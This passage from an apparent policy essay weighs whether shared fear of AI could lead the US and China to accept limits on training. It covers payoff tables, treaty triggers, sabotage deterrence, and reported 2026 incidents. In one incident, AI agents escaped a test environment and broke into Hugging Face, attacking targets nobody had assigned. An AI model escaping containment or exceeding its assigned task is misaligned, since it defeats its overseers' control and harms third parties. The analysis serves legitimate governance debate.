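A third pattern would fit the events of 1963 better than either of these. The channel would change little for a year or two, and then an alarming incident would lead to several agreements within months, whether or not anyone had used the channel. If Vaynman is right, changes of leadership are also worth watching, because an inspected deal becomes more likely when one government is no longer sure what the other wants. Trump's term does not end until January 2029.

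If there is no cap on training in 2028, that would not show who was right, because even the superpowers took nine years to get from a test ban to missile limits. Reporting laws would be better evidence, because the two governments could use the channel in secret but could not hide a reporting duty from the companies that had to obey it.

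## Would greater danger make governments accept limits?

Fear of AI would lead governments to accept limits only if the United States and China both felt it, and both feared a race more than falling behind. In 2026, alarm about one new model brought the two governments back to talks within weeks. They agreed on a warning channel but did not agree to limit development. Optimists think a greater danger would produce a deeper agreement, while sceptics think it would make each side more anxious to stay ahead.

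### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the optimists' best argument by starting from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race. Those people assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, superintelligence would have to arrive too suddenly for rivals to keep up and overcome nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that now protects nuclear powers from attack. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

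If all this is true, a country would have to survive three dangers to win the race. The first is war, because a government that is about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival finishes its project. It might hold back if it did not know about the project, but a project that large would be hard to hide. It might also hold back if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

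The winner could also lose control of the system, which would be strong enough to defeat its owner's armed forces as well as a rival superpower's. The sudden leap in ability that creates the military advantage would leave little time to develop controls. Finally, if the system did obey orders, the few people in charge of it could use it against their own country. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory would probably destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

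They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. The table applies their payoffs to the two countries, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| The US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by cheating on a partner that complies. Here it would lose 8, because its payoff would fall from 10 to 2. If China holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to the United States and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). These are equal when p is 1/9, so the United States should hold back if it is at least 11 percent confident that China will. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, it would need to be at least 50 percent confident. An agreement could therefore work with quite poor inspections, provided that both governments thought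 a race would be terrible.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The argument applies only to governments that expect a decisive military advantage. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the case for racing and their case against it both fail. They also note that the United States has mostly pursued a general technological lead, not superintelligence in particular. A government that mainly wants economic growth may resist a cap for reasons unrelated to nuclear deterrence, and Trump's objections in November to strict rules were partly economic.

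A government that puts survival first may also decide to race. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds the system. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

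The danger to democracy is probably the weakest incentive for governments to accept limits, because the leaders who decide whether to race might themselves gain power. They would worry more if they expected a company or a rival faction to control the system.

Katzke and Futerman also expected that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but warned that more efficient training could change this. By 2026, the leading American companies were using the same models to serve customers and to speed up their own research, so the two were already hard to separate.

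### How danger changes the temptation to cheat

The earlier detection formula shows how much the danger could matter. With a payoff of 20 for cheating, monitors had to catch a cheater 94 percent of the time for a deal to hold. Now suppose the cheater still gains 20 if a secret training run goes well, but loses 30 if it ends in disaster. If the probability of disaster is 0.2, the expected payoff T is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10. The table keeps every other number the same.

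| Probability of disaster | Expected payoff for cheating (T) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 94 percent |
| 0.1 | 15 | 67 percent |
| 0.2 | 10 | 39 percent |
| 0.3 | 5 | 11 percent |
| 0.4 | 0 | None |

At 0.4, cheating is worth less than the 3 a state gets by complying, so states no longer gain by cheating. An open race would also be dangerous, which further strengthens the optimists' case. If racing were worth −1 instead of 1, the detection rate needed at T = 10 would fall from 39 to 19 percent.

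Whether a government complies depends on how probable it believes the danger is. If Washington put the probability at 0.4 and Beijing at 0.1, the United States would comply without inspections, but China would comply only if cheating had at least a 67 percent chance of being detected. Inspections must therefore be good enough to deter the less worried government.

The gain from successful cheating may grow along with the danger. If a more powerful model doubled that gain to 40, T would be 26 at a disaster probability of 0.2. No detection rate is enough when T is above 21. So a more dangerous technology could be harder to limit than a safer one if governments also expected to gain more from it.

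### A limit that waits for a warning sign

Governments that disagree about the danger might still agree on what to do if it appeared. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose partly takes this approach. Oversight would begin at once, but a pause would begin only if safety institutes found an unacceptable risk. The institutes would test each model at intervals during its development and could require the developer to show that risks stayed below a set level.

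A government that doubts the danger would expect to lose little by signing such a treaty. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a pause will ever be necessary, its expected loss is only 5 percent of what it would lose in a pause. A more worried government would expect to lose more but would also value the protection more, so the two could sign the same text for different reasons.

The warning sign would probably appear first in an American laboratory, because American models are more advanced. Pausing development in both countries would then preserve the American lead, while pausing only that model would let China catch up. Both governments would know this when they negotiated the wording of the agreement.

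They would also have to agree on who makes the judgement. Scholefield and colleagues note that China has no single official safety institute, though researchers have identified five Chinese institutions sharing similar work. Secrecy may prevent institutes from thoroughly testing other countries' models. The United States might then depend on Chinese testers to report that a Chinese model was too dangerous. Inspectors would need access before any warning appeared, so governments could not postpone the most intrusive part of the treaty.

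Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a milder trigger for the United States. The government would define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and a company that passed it would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, so they concentrate on preparations that would be useful either way.

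Some of their advice could work against the rest. They want to develop verification technology for countries that distrust each other, but also to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. China may be less willing to negotiate if it thinks the talks are meant to preserve that lead.

### Agreeing in advance how a limit would end

A government may refuse a temporary limit because it fears the limit will become permanent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how past treaties, including the naval limits of 1922 and the main nuclear treaties, dealt with this fear. None specified which achievements would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how long the treaty would last and how a single country could leave.

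Finke compares several conditions that could allow governments to raise a cap on training compute. The table gives some of these judgements.

| Condition for raising the cap | How well it reflects the real risk | How easy it is to verify | How much freedom it leaves governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date passes | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium |
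| Countries set up a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and preparations make enough progress | High | Medium | Medium |

Progress in safety would be the best reason to raise the cap, but researchers do not agree on how much is enough. Finke therefore recommends a cap that takes effect immediately and lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

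Any country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members would have time to respond.

Under this plan, a government that disliked the cap could easily escape it by rejecting every proposed condition until the five years had passed. Finke also warns that developers who expected the cap to end could spend the time preparing to race. Governments have used exit clauses before. The United States left a treaty on missile defences in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a year later. But the two most important signatories might never agree to a cap without an exit.

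### Why governments may refuse anyway

Sceptics think a country asked to accept a limit will always see it differently from the country proposing it. Chinese officials have long suspected that American proposals are traps, and some American politicians now say the same about China. Republican congresswoman Kat Cammack wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*. Mint's *America versus China* reported that when the heads of several American AI companies urged slower development in September 2026, Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy".

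Beijing rejected the same idea for the opposite reason. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed slower development together with tighter export controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed this as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as saying the aim was to uphold an American monopoly. Chinese suspicion was reasonable in this case, because the plan was openly designed to keep China behind.

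A country that expects to catch up also has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. The Brussels Times points out that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States and could connect new data centres without the same local opposition. Estimates of the American lead vary. In September, Trump put it at a year or more, according to CBS News, while Finke assumes about seven months. A Mozilla report cited by Mint found a gap of 4.4 months between the best closed American models and the best models that anyone can download, many of which are Chinese.

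A cap set well above today's level would let China catch up, and such terms are the most likely to persuade it. But American negotiators might see them as a repeat of past mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times, Beijing has often secured concessions by presenting itself as the weaker party. American officials have learned to distrust such terms because they came to think that the agreements on China's entry to the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity had put American companies at a disadvantage.

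China's leaders may also not believe in the danger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Week, says they do not see AI as an existential threat to humanity. Chinese companies have limited compute, so the point at which AI improves itself beyond human control seems far off to them. Chan thinks Beijing worries more that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. That fear might lead to strict rules on what chatbots say, but it gives Beijing little reason to cap training.

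Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who took part in the Swiss talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claims. He told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's Mythos model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". But despair about being behind is different from fear of the technology, and it could just as easily make China race harder as accept limits.

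A crisis could make matters worse if each side blamed the other. Bessent has already cited cyberattacks that used Chinese models as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council is more hopeful, and told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would continue until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider. Most of CFR's respondents also expected that a serious accident would help governance. The effect would depend largely on the kind of accident. If a system escaped from its own developer and harmed people in both countries, neither government could easily treat it as an attack. Washington would probably respond with sanctions first if a Chinese model shut down American hospitals.

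### Could threats of sabotage replace a treaty?

Some strategists think states could restrain each other without signing anything. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and others described a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries sabotage any rival project that threatens to give its owner dominance. Barnett and Scher (2025) analyse a similar arrangement in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. If each country expects the other to interfere, neither gains much by rushing, and development slows even if nobody carries out an attack.

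This needs no inspectors and far less cooperation than a treaty, and it works even if the two governments distrust each other completely. It also uses the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman present as a reason not to race.

But each country must be able to see what the other is building and to damage it. Barnett and Scher explain that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough to let a rival government in. Companies that protect themselves better against foreign spies would therefore weaken the deterrent. Large data centres are easy to find and attack, but the threat would no longer work if developers could train dangerous models at smaller sites.

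The two countries would also need a shared idea of what would provoke an attack. Otherwise, one might bomb or hack a site that the other considered an ordinary business. To make its threat clear, a government would have to say which projects it would not tolerate, and its rival would probably answer with demands of its own, which would bring them close to negotiating a limit.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage, and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as low under a coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and they work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt. Katzke and Futerman cite some other evidence for the concern about war, from a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Sabotage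 might slow a race for a while, but it is a poor substitute for a treaty if the aim is to avoid a catastrophe.

### What the alarms of 2026 achieved

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the time Trump left for Beijing about five weeks later, American and Chinese officials had quietly discussed an emergency channel. The Los Angeles Times reported that shared alarm about Mythos prompted the discussions. Jake Sullivan, who had failed to interest the incoming Trump team in such talks, said everything had changed "in the past few weeks".

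A second alarm followed on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped a test environment. The two governments agreed on the incident channel in late September, less than six months after the Mythos announcement. According to CBS News, Trump told reporters the day they announced it that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said that a country in the lead does not open up to its rival.

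Sceptics have the stronger case so far, because two serious warnings in four months did not produce even an offer of a mutual limit. The leader and the follower both had a chance to propose restraint and declined. Optimists can point out that an administration with little interest in talks changed its mind within weeks, although nobody had died.

Still, 2026 was a weak test of the idea that shared danger leads to limits. Mythos frightened governments mainly because it could break into other people's computers, which made it valuable as well as dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in was closer to the loss of control that both sides should fear, but it did little damage. Neither threatened a state's survival, which is the danger Katzke and Futerman have in mind. The alarms show that fear can produce talks very quickly. They also pushed Washington to restrict its own companies' models, which it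 could do without trusting China.

### Companies that would slow down only together

Many people in the AI industry now want governments to help them slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but it does not ask for a slowdown.

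*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that a group of agents could attack targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei thought a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei also argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could now study models powerful enough to misbehave in serious ways.

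The proposed plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the essay. The Brussels Times reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted the idea.

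This support has limits. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei would not accept a slowdown that let China overtake the United States. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit in American law would bind Anthropic's domestic competitors but not its Chinese ones.

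In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A commercial motive makes such a warning easier for Beijing to dismiss, even if the warning is right. Chinese officials might take it more seriously if American companies offered a concession that China wants, such as dropping their support for chip controls.

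The companies can still make a treaty easier by letting outside evaluators work inside American laboratories. The evaluators will learn what an inspector needs to see and which secrets an inspection might expose, though not whether either government would allow the other's inspectors in.

### Pressure from voters and Congress

American voters could push their government towards limits more effectively than the companies can. The Brussels Times cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Many of these voters worry about their electricity bills, so cheaper power or a different site might satisfy them. Even so, a country that struggles to build data centres gives up less by accepting a cap.

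Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, the magazine Reason reported in November. The bill has not become law. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027, according to VOA.

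In the ozone negotiations, rules at home gave American chemical companies a reason to support international ones. If Congress limited American AI companies, they would likewise have a strong reason to lobby for a matching limit on China. They might also lobby to repeal the law, which would be easier than persuading the Chinese government. Sceptics would say that such a law would only hold back the United States.

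The main pressure against accepting limits is financial. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth is in those shares. A president who accepted a cap would risk shrinking the savings of millions of voters to protect them from a danger that many of them have never seen.

### Evidence that would favour each side

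Another promise to keep AI under human control or another appeal from company leaders would fit both views. We would learn more from how governments react to damaging events and to offers that involve sacrifice.

| Development | Reaction that would favour the optimists | Reaction that would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| A serious accident with an AI system | The two governments investigate together and discuss limits | Each blames the other and speeds up its own programme |
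| New evidence that AI can escape control | Chinese leaders restrict their own laboratories because of it | Beijing dismisses it as an American excuse |
| A much smaller American lead | Washington offers a cap while it is still ahead | Washington tightens chip controls and spends more |
| A limit in American law | American companies lobby for China to match it, and Beijing negotiates | Companies lobby for repeal because China has no such limit |
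| An American offer of chips in return for inspections | Beijing makes a counter-offer | Beijing refuses to discuss inspections on any terms |

An accident in a Chinese laboratory would be especially informative. Mythos and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were both American, so Beijing could treat them as problems its rival had created.
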